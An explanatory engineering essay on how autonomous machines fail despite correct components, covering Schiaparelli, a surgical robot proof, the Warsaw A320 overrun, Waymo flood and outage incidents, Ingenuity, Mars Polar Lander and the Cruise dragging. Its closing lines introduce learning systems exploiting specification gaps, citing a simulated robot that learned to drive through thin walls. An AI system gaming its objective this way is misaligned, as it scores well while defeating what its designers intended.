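| 14:46:46 | The software accepts the radar data | A consistency check has failed for over 5 seconds, but landing without radar is impossible |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute and back shell | The calculated altitude is below the release limit |
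| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start | Braking follows the release of the parachute |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop | The calculated energy is below the cut-off |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second | It has fallen freely from about 3.7 kilometres |

The consistency check detected that the radar and the attitude estimate disagreed. But the designers had considered only radar faults, so the software never checked the attitude estimate for errors, even though an upside-down lander could not have received radar echoes from the ground.

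The thruster cut-off depended on the sum of the lander's energy due to height and its energy due to speed. In Martian gravity, an altitude of −3.6 kilometres contributes about −13,000 joules per kilogram. To offset that, the lander would have had to be falling at about 160 metres per second, faster than it was going when it hit the ground. The thrusters therefore stopped after the minimum of 3 seconds instead of running for the 30 seconds given in ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

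Unlike the design of the drone's monitor, Schiaparelli's simulator included orientation. It modelled the lander in six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for attitude. But the inquiry found that its parachute model left out the fluctuations in area and pull that occur when a parachute opens at supersonic speed, and that these fluctuations alone could explain the lander's high rotation rates. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the same deployment with a more detailed model, a significant number of runs exceeded the sensor's limit.

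The project also missed a warning from its Monte Carlo analysis, which ran a simulation many times with randomly varied conditions. The analysis had shown that rotation rates above 150° per second were possible, but nobody investigated how much worse the rotation might get if several unfavourable conditions coincided. Tolker-Nielsen argues that Monte Carlo results become meaningless when one of the underlying models is unrepresentative, and recommends adding a worst-case analysis.

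Only the right kind of test would have helped. The project had cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop, but that test would have been subsonic, and the violent parachute forces grow rapidly above 1.4 times the speed of sound. A test of how the sensor behaved when saturated would have been more useful, but nobody ran one after the supplier delivered the sensor.

The inquiry calls the long-lasting flag the fundamental cause of the crash, but this component problem is connected to the modelling problem. The engineers expected rotation rates well below the sensor's limit, so they did not treat saturation as a danger and had little reason to check how the sensor handled it. After the crash, ESA was able to reproduce the negative altitude in computer simulations by giving the control system the erroneous sensor information.

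### A surgical robot and the angle between two planes

A formal proof can also expose an orientation fault before it causes an accident. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm for a Surgical Robot*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) analysed an experimental robot for operations at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a safe volume with flat virtual boundaries, and the robot is supposed to keep the tool's tip inside it.

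Within a distance D of a boundary, the control algorithm removes part of any motion towards it. If v is the tool's velocity, d its distance from the boundary and n a unit vector pointing to the safe side, the new velocity is

v − (1 − d/D)(v·n)n

At the boundary, d is zero, so the tool can slide along the boundary but not through it. With several boundaries, the algorithm corrects for each in turn.

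The researchers first modelled a single boundary, fixed along one axis, and a robot that reacted instantly, and they proved this version safe. When they added the robot's real delay of up to 18.2 milliseconds, they found that a fast tool could cross the slow zone between two control decisions. They redesigned the algorithm to predict the tool's path and proved it safe for one boundary at any angle. But when they tried to prove it safe for several boundaries, they found a counterexample in which the tool slips out where two boundaries meet at an acute angle.

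For example, suppose a horizontal floor meets a boundary that rises from it at 60°, and the tip of the tool is in the corner between them. The surgeon pushes horizontally into the corner at 10 millimetres per second. The formula makes no correction for the floor, because the motion is parallel to it. The correction for the sloping boundary removes the 8.7 millimetres per second directed into it, but it also pushes the tool downwards, through the floor, at 4.3 millimetres per second. If the algorithm handles the boundaries in the opposite order, the tool goes through the sloping one at 2.2 millimetres per second. The problem doesn't occur when boundaries meet at 90° or more, because neither correction then points into the other boundary.

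The researchers fixed this by slowing the whole motion instead of subtracting part of it. Slowing the tool doesn't change its direction, so a correction for one boundary cannot push it through another. They then proved the new algorithm safe for any number of boundaries in any position and orientation. The proof has 156,024 steps and takes 70 minutes to check on a laptop. One disadvantage for the surgeon is that the tool now sticks at a boundary instead of sliding along it.

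This is limited evidence that proof finds faults that testing misses. Kouskoulas and colleagues describe only one test of the robot, a procedure on a cadaver. The robot's designers already knew of an irregularity at acute angles, and the attempted proof settled whether it mattered in practice. The comparison between models is more informative, since under the same method the algorithm passed for one boundary but failed once the model included the angle between two boundaries.

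Verification can therefore catch orientation faults when the model includes the relevant orientation. Even the final surgical theorem omits the tool's orientation, because it covers only the tip's position. If the surgeon tilts the tool, its shaft could touch tissue outside the safe volume while the tip stays inside, and the theorem would still hold.

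## What happens when the ground differs from the model?

A machine can have its orientation right and still fail because of the surface beneath it. The ground provides grip, which limits how hard a vehicle can brake or turn. It also reflects light and laser pulses back to the sensors, and the software uses these to work out how the vehicle is moving and what lies ahead. Near the ground, the surface blocks the air that an aircraft's rotors push down, which changes the lift. These effects vary from place to place and hour to hour, so models often reduce them to constants or leave them out.

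### Grip and stopping distance

A tyre can push against the ground with a force of at most μN. Here N is the load pressing the tyre onto the surface, and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number that depends on both the tyre and the surface. On level ground, the total load is the vehicle's weight, mg, so the greatest possible deceleration is μmg/m, or μg. A vehicle that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The shortest stopping distance is therefore

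d = v²/(2μg)

A vehicle braking from 10 metres per second needs 7.3 metres to stop when the friction coefficient is 0.7, a typical value for dry asphalt, and 25.5 metres when it is 0.2, which is plausible for packed snow or a smooth wet floor. After 7.3 metres on the slippery surface, the vehicle is still moving at 8.5 metres per second, because the brakes have removed only 29% of its kinetic energy.

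In the theorem about the robot and the wall, the guaranteed braking power b can be at most μg. An engineer who fixes μ at 0.7 therefore sets b at 6.9 metres per second squared. On a mopped floor where μ is 0.2, the robot can brake at only 2.0, so the proof no longer applies.

One remedy is to assume the lowest friction the robot could ever meet. The proof then applies on every floor with at least that much grip, but the robot has to be more cautious than necessary on floors with more. A robot designed for a friction of 0.2 has to keep 25.5 metres clear at 10 metres per second even on dry concrete, or slow to 5.3 metres per second to stop within 7.3 metres. For wet ice, with a friction of perhaps 0.05, the distance at 10 metres per second is 102 metres. Most designers would assume a higher friction, and the guarantee then depends on their judgement of where the robot will go. The robot can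 sometimes detect low grip while braking, but by then it may have too little room left to stop.

The formula also holds only if the tyres carry the vehicle's full weight. If something else carries a share s of the weight, the load on the tyres falls and the braking distance becomes v²/(2μg(1 − s)), which is twice as long when s is one half. An aircraft's wings still carry some of its weight just after touchdown, and deep water can carry some of a car's.

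### A wet runway in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* reprints central passages from the Polish investigating commission's March 1994 report.

The A320 slows down on the runway with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. The spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. The reversers turn engine thrust forwards. Either could be disastrous in flight, so the aircraft's automatic systems released them only when sensor readings indicated a landing. Accounts of the exact conditions differ. These are the ones in the commission's description of the braking system:

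| Device | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs, with at least 6,300 kg on each, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs |
| Wheel brakes, normal mode | Wheels on both legs turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

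The commission's narrative of the flight is slightly inconsistent with this, since it ties the wheel brakes to the 72-knot figure. The crew could bypass the brake condition by switching off the anti-skid system, but they could not override the conditions on the other two devices.

The pilots had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction that can reduce an aircraft's lift. They added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as the airline's manual allowed, and lowered the right wing to counter a crosswind. A tailwind further increased the aircraft's speed over the ground. The flight recorder showed that this tailwind was 18 knots at touchdown, above the aircraft's limit of 10. The aircraft therefore landed fast, far down the runway and on one main leg.

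| Time (UTC) | Distance along the runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | The right main leg touches the runway |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | The crew selects full reverse thrust, without effect |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | The left main leg touches the runway |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | The spoilers are fully open |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | The reversers reach full power |
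| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | The aircraft leaves the runway |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | Not applicable | The aircraft hits the embankment |

The delay of about nine seconds followed from a "very light touch" of the runway, in the report's words. Each of the two main legs had to carry at least 6,300 kg, which together is about a fifth of the aircraft's 58,900 kg. Lift takes weight off the legs, and it grows with the square of airspeed. The right leg touched down at about 152 knots, when the commission would have expected about 130 for that weight. At the same angle to the air, the wings produce 36% more lift at the higher speed. The commission concluded that both shock absorbers could compress far enough only once the airspeed had fallen to 136 knots.

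The spoilers could also open in response to wheel speed, but that condition was not met while the left wheels were still in the air. The design was also circular, because the software required weight on the wheels before it would open the spoilers, and opening the spoilers would have put weight on the wheels.

Braking immediately would probably have kept the aircraft on the runway, though not by much. The aircraft covered 755 metres between the first contact, when the right leg touched, and the second, which left 1,275 metres of runway. Over those 1,275 metres it slowed from 154 to 72 knots, an average deceleration of 1.9 metres per second squared. At that rate it needed about 1,630 metres to stop from the second contact. With the same average deceleration from the first contact, it would have needed about 1,990 metres and had 2,030. The commission's own average for the rollout, 2.1 metres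 per second squared, gives a larger margin of about 200 metres.

Water on the runway also reduced braking. To stop in the remaining 1,275 metres, the aircraft needed an average deceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared, a rate it briefly exceeded but could not sustain. The commission found that the aircraft had probably been aquaplaning, or riding on a film of water, from early in the rollout, which it attributed to several millimetres of standing water, the high speed and considerable wear on three of the four main tyres. The wheel brakes took effect only about four seconds after the left leg touched down. On the concrete at the end of the runway, the locked wheels slid on a cushion of steam, and the deceleration fell by about 30% over the last 180 metres. The commission estimated that without this loss of grip, the aircraft would have left the runway at 65 knots instead of 72.

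The landing logic did what its designers had specified. It relied on the assumption that when an aircraft is on the runway, its wheels carry enough weight or turn fast enough to show it. In Jackson and Zave's terms, this is a claim about the environment. At Warsaw, the aircraft landed at high speed and on one leg in a crosswind, which made the claim false. Standing water also weakens the assumption, because a wheel that slides on water may not spin up properly. The assumption was therefore least reliable in the conditions where the crew most needed to brake early.

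In its statement of cause, the commission lists first the flight crew's "incorrect decisions and actions" after the wind shear warning. It also lists the design features that limited the use of the brakes, and a lack of information in the manual about how much runway a faster landing needs. In a later analysis of the accident, Höhl and Ladkin objected that the report's conclusions left out other causal factors that mattered.

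The body of the report gives this objection some support. The statement of cause does not mention the embankment, which stood 90 metres beyond the end of the runway and was not described in the official airport information. It also omits the worn tyres, which are among the findings. The impact with the embankment killed the pilot in the right seat and broke open the fuel tanks, and smoke from the fire that followed probably killed the passenger. At 72 knots, the aircraft needed roughly another 360 metres to stop at its average deceleration on the runway. On open ground it would still have overrun, but both people might have survived. The landing logic therefore helps to explain why the aircraft left the runway, but only partly explains why two people died.

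### Driverless cars and floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek (AJC, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026).

Waymo restricted its service the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The defect was that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detected a flooded lane it might be unable to cross.

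Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so it is unclear why the software continued. The car had detected the water, so its sensors had worked at least partly. Its rules may have treated water mainly as a loss of grip, for which slowing down is a sensible response. At 40 miles per hour, the stopping distance is 23 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.7 and 82 metres with 0.2, and halving the speed cuts each distance to a quarter. Most water on roads is shallow, so slowing down and continuing is nearly always right.

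Deep water can float a car, and its depth is hard to judge by looking at the surface from a distance. Suppose a car weighs 2,200 kg and has an underside of 8 square metres. Until water leaks in, every 10 centimetres of water above the level of the underside supports 800 kg of the car's weight. The tyres lose more than a third of their load at the first 10 centimetres, and the car floats at less than 30. A current can carry it away before it floats. Driving more slowly doesn't restore the lost load, and it may keep the car in the water for longer.

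Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads by changing their maps and adding weather restrictions for times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. All the affected cars had these changes by 20 April. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) recorded that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to submit an amended report describing it.

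The interim remedy tries to make an environment assumption true, that cars on faster roads will not meet deep floods, without improving a car's ability to assess water. It depends on knowing in time where floods will occur. Later in May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the rush hour, and several Waymo cars got stuck. Waymo told AJC that it already had flood precautions in place, but that the flooding had started before a flash flood advisory was issued. One passenger, a videographer for the newspaper, spent two and a half hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes. Waymo paused its service in the city, as it had in San Antonio.

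Stopping can also cause problems. During a storm on 18 November 2026, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street, blocking one of the few passable lanes and making the traffic jam worse (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day because of the rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The incident provides little evidence about whether the recall fixed the original fault, which concerned faster roads, but it shows why stopping for all water would be a poor substitute for judging whether a car can get through.

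### Featureless sand on Mars

The ground can also cause errors in a machine that isn't touching it. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made the first powered flight on another planet in 2021. Its designers planned up to five flights, but it made 72. On its last flight, on 18 January 2024, it landed hard and broke its rotor blades.

Mars has no satellite positioning system, so Ingenuity estimated its own motion with an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Adding up the accelerations gives velocity, but small errors add up too. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains how a camera pointing at the ground corrected them:

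1. The camera takes a picture, about 30 times a second.
2. The software predicts where features from earlier pictures, such as rocks and sand ripples, should now appear.
3. It finds where they actually appear.
4. It uses the difference to correct its estimates of position, velocity and attitude.

The features have to stand out from their surroundings. *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters* (Delaune, 2021) describes how the software divided each picture into nine tiles and kept up to 28 of the highest-contrast corner-like points in each. The software then followed each point from picture to picture by comparing a patch of 11 by 11 pixels. It discarded points whose movement didn't fit the rest, such as those on the helicopter's own shadow.

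To turn a shift in the picture into a speed, the software also needs the distance to the ground, which a laser rangefinder measures. Each pixel covers an angle of 3.6 milliradians, or about 4.3 centimetres of ground from a height of 12 metres. If a pebble directly below shifts by ten pixels in a third of a second at that height, and the helicopter's tilt doesn't change, the helicopter is moving at about 1.3 metres per second. On smooth sand, one patch of 11 by 11 pixels looks much like the next, so the software can't tell how far the ground has shifted in the picture.

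Before the mission, Grip, Lam and colleagues explained in *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter* that they had favoured robustness over accuracy and over the ability to navigate in complex terrain. The software assumed that all the features lay on a roughly flat plane of known slope, so they planned to fly only over fairly flat ground, where the height varied by no more than about 10% of the flight height. The landing gear could tolerate a sideways speed of up to 0.5 metres per second.

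As the mission went on, Ingenuity left the terrain it was designed for. On Flight 9, it crossed an ancient lake bed with sharp slopes and had a position error of 38.5 metres after flying 625 metres. On its first five flights, the drift had been only about 1 to 2%. The sloping ground, which had plenty of texture, caused the larger position error, but Delaune noted that the velocity estimates remained accurate enough for smooth flight.

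By January 2024, Ingenuity was flying over steep and relatively featureless sand ripples. At a briefing covered by the trade publication SpaceNews, the investigators described its last flights. On Flight 70, the navigation system was beginning to have problems, though still within the range of past experience. On Flight 71, it triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter landed while moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design limit, without apparent damage. Flight 72 was a short vertical hop to help the operators work out where the helicopter was.

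NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the timeline of that hop. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began descending after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

An uncorrected velocity estimate can go badly wrong in 12 seconds. If the software misjudges the helicopter's tilt by 1°, it mistakes a small part of Martian gravity, 0.065 metres per second squared, for sideways acceleration. After 12 seconds, the estimated velocity is wrong by 0.8 metres per second. The controller tries to keep the estimate at zero, so the helicopter drifts at that speed, which is above the landing limit. The speed on Flight 71 shows that larger errors were possible, perhaps because the software also matched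 the wrong features.

The camera could not have prevented the failed landing at the last moment either, because the software was designed to ignore its pictures during the final part of every descent to keep the velocity estimate smooth. This had helped on Flight 6, when a lost picture gave all later ones the wrong timestamps and the helicopter swung back and forth by more than 20° until it stopped using them and levelled out. On Flight 72, it meant that any velocity error present when the software stopped using the pictures would remain until touchdown.

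The investigators think the helicopter most likely hit the slope of a ripple while moving quickly sideways, then pitched and rolled so suddenly that the spinning blades bent beyond their limits and all four broke off about a third of the way from the tip. Photographs of disturbed sand support the fast sideways landing. The order of events around touchdown is less certain, because fatigue or unnoticed damage from Flight 71 may have caused blades to break just before the landing. Grip, who presented the findings, named "visually bland terrain" as the root cause, possibly combined with steep local slopes.

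Engineers already knew that sand with few visible features was a danger. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes dunes at Meridiani Planum, where the rover Opportunity worked, that had too little texture for camera navigation and sometimes made it fail completely. A rover in that position can stop and look elsewhere, but a helicopter has to stay in control until it lands.

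Ingenuity's designers chose a simple model of the ground that suited five flights in a pebbly area, and it worked for many more. But those successes were mostly over textured ground, so they gave little indication of how the helicopter would cope over sand.

### Air near the ground

Even a surface with good grip and plenty of texture affects a drone that flies close to it. The ground slows the air beneath the rotor, so the rotor produces more thrust for the same power. This is called ground effect. A standard approximation for a single rotor of radius R at height z is

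thrust near the ground / thrust in open air = 1/(1 − (R/4z)²)

The gain is about 1.6% at a height of two rotor radii, about 7% at one radius, and about 33% at half a radius, although the formula becomes unreliable that low. A quadcopter's rotors also disturb one another's airflow, so its real gain may differ.

A controller that assumes a fixed relationship between throttle and thrust will produce too much thrust in the last part of a landing. If it commands a hover at one rotor radius above the ground, the extra 7% of thrust accelerates the drone upwards at about 0.65 metres per second squared. The drone may float above the ground instead of settling. If it flies off the edge of a table, it loses the extra lift almost at once and drops. VeriDrone's crash came from a throttle calibration that was wrong for the whole aircraft, but ground effect can make even a carefully measured calibration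 wrong for the last few centimetres.

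## How do correct behaviours combine into a failure?

A controller's environment includes other controllers as well as the floor and the weather. A driverless car has separate software for detecting collisions, pulling over and asking for help, and it shares the road with cars that run the same programs. A single model of all this is usually too large to verify, so engineers often use assume-guarantee reasoning, which means proving each component correct on stated assumptions about the others and then checking that the others meet those assumptions. For two components with assumptions A₁ and A₂ and guarantees G₁ and G₂, the argument runs:

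1. If A₁ holds, component 1 ensures G₁.
2. If A₂ holds, component 2 ensures G₂.
3. G₂ implies A₁, and G₁ implies A₂.
4. Therefore G₁ and G₂ both hold.

The argument can fail at step 3 if component 2 is free to do something that breaks A₁. It can also fail at step 4, because each guarantee depends on the other and there may be no independent reason for either to hold.

### Two robots in a corridor

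Two of the robots from the wall theorem drive towards each other in a corridor, each with a speed of 1 metre per second and brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second squared. Each may keep driving until the other is about 0.6 metres away, which is enough to stop short of a wall because stopping takes 0.5 metres. Two approaching robots together need 1 metre, so they collide while each is still moving at about 0.6 metres per second. Both robots behave as their proofs allow, but each proof assumes that the obstacle ahead stands still, and each robot breaks that assumption for the other by moving.

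Suppose the engineers now add a rule for giving way. Part of the corridor is wide enough for only one robot, and a robot may enter it only if no other robot is inside or waiting at the far end. The engineers prove two properties of each robot:

- It never shares the narrow part with another robot, assuming that the other robot follows the rule.
- It eventually gets through, assuming that any robot waiting at the far end eventually gets through.

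Both proofs are correct. When two robots arrive at opposite ends at the same time, each waits for the other, which prevents a collision but leaves both permanently stuck.

The first property is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. The second is a progress property (also called liveness), which requires that something good eventually happens. Circular reasoning works for the safety property because a violation must have a first moment. The robots start outside the narrow part, and if both have followed the rule up to one decision, both follow it at the next, so there is no first decision at which they could break it.

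A progress property is never violated at a particular moment. A robot that has waited for an hour has not yet violated it, because the robot might get through in the next minute. The engineers have proved only that each robot gets through if the other does, which is true whether both get through or neither does.

Adding times exposes the circle. If each robot has to wait for the other and then needs c seconds to cross, their finishing times must satisfy

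T₁ ≥ T₂ + c and T₂ ≥ T₁ + c

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2c, which is impossible for any crossing that takes time. One repair lets the robot with the lower serial number go first. Its progress then depends only on the other robot staying out, which is a safety property, and the other robot's progress depends on the first one's. This removes the circular dependence, but the proof now assumes that the first robot doesn't break down partway across.

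An engineer who checks only for collisions would approve robots that stand still forever. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee in the 104 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed. Some projects do check for these standstills, called deadlocks. One example, from the survey by Luckcuck and colleagues, involves two agents that cooperate to move objects.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander as it arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999 and never regained it. The lander sent no data during the descent, so investigators had to rely on its design and on ground tests. In *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board at JPL, which managed the mission, traced the probable cause to an interaction between the legs and the landing software.

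The lander unfolded its three legs at about 1,500 metres, while still on its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to shut down the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and set a flag if two readings in a row showed touchdown. The flag could shut down the engines only below 40 metres.

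The sensors tended to produce a brief false signal as the legs unfolded. If that signal lasted long enough for two readings, the rest followed:

| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored flag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legs unfold | Touchdown, for a few hundredths of a second | Changes to "touchdown" | None, because engine shutdown is still disabled |
| The lander reaches 40 metres, about 63 seconds later | No touchdown | Still "touchdown" | The sensor passes a health check, and the software enables shutdown |
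| The software next runs its landing check | No touchdown | Still "touchdown" | The engines shut down |

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second at that point. After falling freely for 40 metres in Martian gravity, it would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

Each part of this design had a good reason. The software began reading the sensors early to avoid sudden changes in processor load, which had caused problems on other missions. Requiring two readings filtered out shorter glitches. The health check at 40 metres was meant to disable any sensor stuck on "touchdown", but it used the current readings, not the flag, and the false signal had ended long before.

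In assume-guarantee terms, the landing software assumed that two touchdown readings in a row meant contact with the ground, but unfolding the legs could also produce those readings. Engineers had seen the false signals in leg tests, but the software designers did not know about them. A system requirement not to use the sensor data until shortly before landing might have prevented the fault, but the software requirements document omitted it. The software therefore met its written specification, and no test covered the missing requirement. The project for the next lander fixed the fault with one line of code that cleared the touchdown flag before each check.

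The board had good evidence that the fault could occur. Engineers unfolded the legs of the next lander twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two readings. In each test, at least one leg gave a signal of 25 milliseconds or more, which would have caused a premature shutdown during a real descent.

Even so, the board called this only the probable cause. It saw "little doubt" about the explanation but could not rule out other failures without data from the descent. Thomas Young, presenting the findings of a separate assessment team, called it the most probable cause, Spaceflight Now reported. Young said the legs unfolded at about 4.8 kilometres, not 1,500 metres, but the explanation holds either way because the flag would have stayed set from either height.

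Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts had listed a premature touchdown signal among the things that could go wrong. The team had no concerns after the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software. But the software did not behave as intended, so a description of the intended behaviour could not reveal the fault.

### A robotaxi that pulled over

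On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) released an outside investigation that included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and reconstructed the sequence as follows:

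1. The software detected a collision and used the last tracked position of the object to work out where the impact had been. The pedestrian was low on the ground and mostly hidden from the car's laser scanners, which could see only a raised leg. The tracked position was wrong, and the software recorded a side impact.
2. The software treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one. The prescribed response was to stop in the outermost lane, not to make an emergency stop.
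3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.
4. The car moved forward, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. One of its side cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software did not track them.
5. The pedestrian's body resisted the motion, and one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others'. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and brought the car to a halt.

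Pulling over after a minor knock is sensible, because a stationary car can obstruct traffic and emergency vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the manoeuvre as a way to minimise safety risks and other disruption. It is also reasonable to locate an impact from tracked positions when the sensors have a clear view, and to check the map before choosing a place to stop. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. The software relied on the label "side impact" when it pulled over, and no other part of it ensured that nobody was there.

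The word "correct" needs qualification here because the label was wrong. Either a perfect detector or a pull-over routine that did not depend on one would have prevented the dragging. Koopman (2024) argues for the second approach in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, writing that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every pedestrian is, including anyone who might be underneath, and that a short wait for remote staff is justified. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman also suggests that criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved off so quickly.

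One unplanned interaction in this case may have limited the harm. The response to mismatched wheels was not designed to protect people under the car, but without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At the estimated rate, the expected number of such collisions over that distance was between 0.05 and 0.5, so Cruise could easily have gone years without discovering the problem through ordinary driving.

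### When a whole fleet asks for help

Remote staff can also become the weak point when many cars need them at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

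Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large power outage, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. A backlog built up, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first put its cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller outages.

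Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars share 20 remote workers, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so the team can handle 40 requests a minute. If each car asks once every half-hour, about 27 requests arrive each minute and the team keeps up. If a power cut makes each moving car ask every 10 minutes, 80 requests a minute arrive at first. The backlog grows until 400 cars are waiting, when the 400 still moving send only the 40 requests a minute that the team can handle. Half the fleet is then at a standstill, and each car that asks for help waits 10 minutes for an answer.

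Testing one car would not reveal the delay, because it depends on how many other cars are asking for help. In normal conditions, cars need help at different times and for different reasons, so a small team can serve a large fleet, but a power cut makes them all need help at the same time for the same reason.

As in the corridor, every car that waits is following a safe rule, but the cars fail to make progress. They can also end up waiting for one another in a circle. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. The standstill can itself endanger other people. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake,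 flood or fire.

It isn't clear how much of the disruption the backlog caused. Waymo did not publish the number of stalled cars, the number of requests or the waiting times. Axios reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have lost contact altogether.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it may also remove a useful check. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where the four-way-stop rule is wrong. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026, partly because of problems at manually controlled junctions.

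### Why engineers can't check every combination

Checking behaviours in pairs may not be enough, because a failure can depend on three at once. In the Cruise collision, the car moved off because the software misread the impact, chose to pull over and rejected the car's position on the map. If any one of the three had been different, the car would probably have stayed where it was. Checking groups of three means checking many more combinations. Ten behaviours form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while 20 behaviours form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

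The 45 pairs also leave out the 10 in which a behaviour interacts with a copy of itself. These matter for fleets, because a behaviour that is a minor nuisance in one car can block a street when many cars do it. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a van in San Francisco, apparently because none of them would cross a double solid line to pass it.

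Telephone engineers had the same problem when they added optional services to their networks, and they called it feature interaction. Suppose Ann's phone blocks calls to Carl, and Bob's phone forwards all his calls to Carl. If Ann calls Bob, she reaches Carl despite the block, even though both services work as designed.

One way to reduce the work, taken from research on feature interaction, is to test many combinations at once. If each of 10 features can be on or off, a single test covers one of the four possible settings for each of the 45 pairs. Six well-chosen tests can cover all four settings of every pair, and 13 can cover all eight settings of every group of three. This is efficient for features that a tester can switch on and off, but it doesn't cover timing. Mars Polar Lander's leg deployment and landing software were both active in every full descent, and whether they caused a failure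 depended on a difference of a few milliseconds in how long a signal lasted.

Model checking can explore timing too, by searching a combined model of two features for a state in which one violates the other's requirements. The model has to include whatever connects the features, so one in which the legs unfold without producing a false signal would have passed.

Another approach is to accept that conflicts will occur and rank the features so that, for example, "stay still" overrides "pull over". This settles what the machine does even when nobody predicted the conflict, but the machine can still choose the wrong action if its information is wrong. Cruise's software already reserved its emergency stop for more severe collisions, but it misclassified the collision.

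Engineers can also avoid checking many pairs of features together by listing what each feature uses, because two features that share no sensor, actuator, data or other resource cannot affect each other. But it is hard to make the list complete. For Mars Polar Lander, it would have had to include the jolt of the unfolding legs, which reached the landing software through a sensor meant to detect the ground. For a Waymo car, it would have to include the remote staff and every other car waiting for an answer from them.

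## How do learning systems exploit gaps in a task specification?

Engineers can't check every combination of behaviours, but many of the dangerous ones rarely come up in ordinary operation. Training can make some of them more common because it reinforces whatever scores well. One simulated robot, for example, learned to drive through thin walls.

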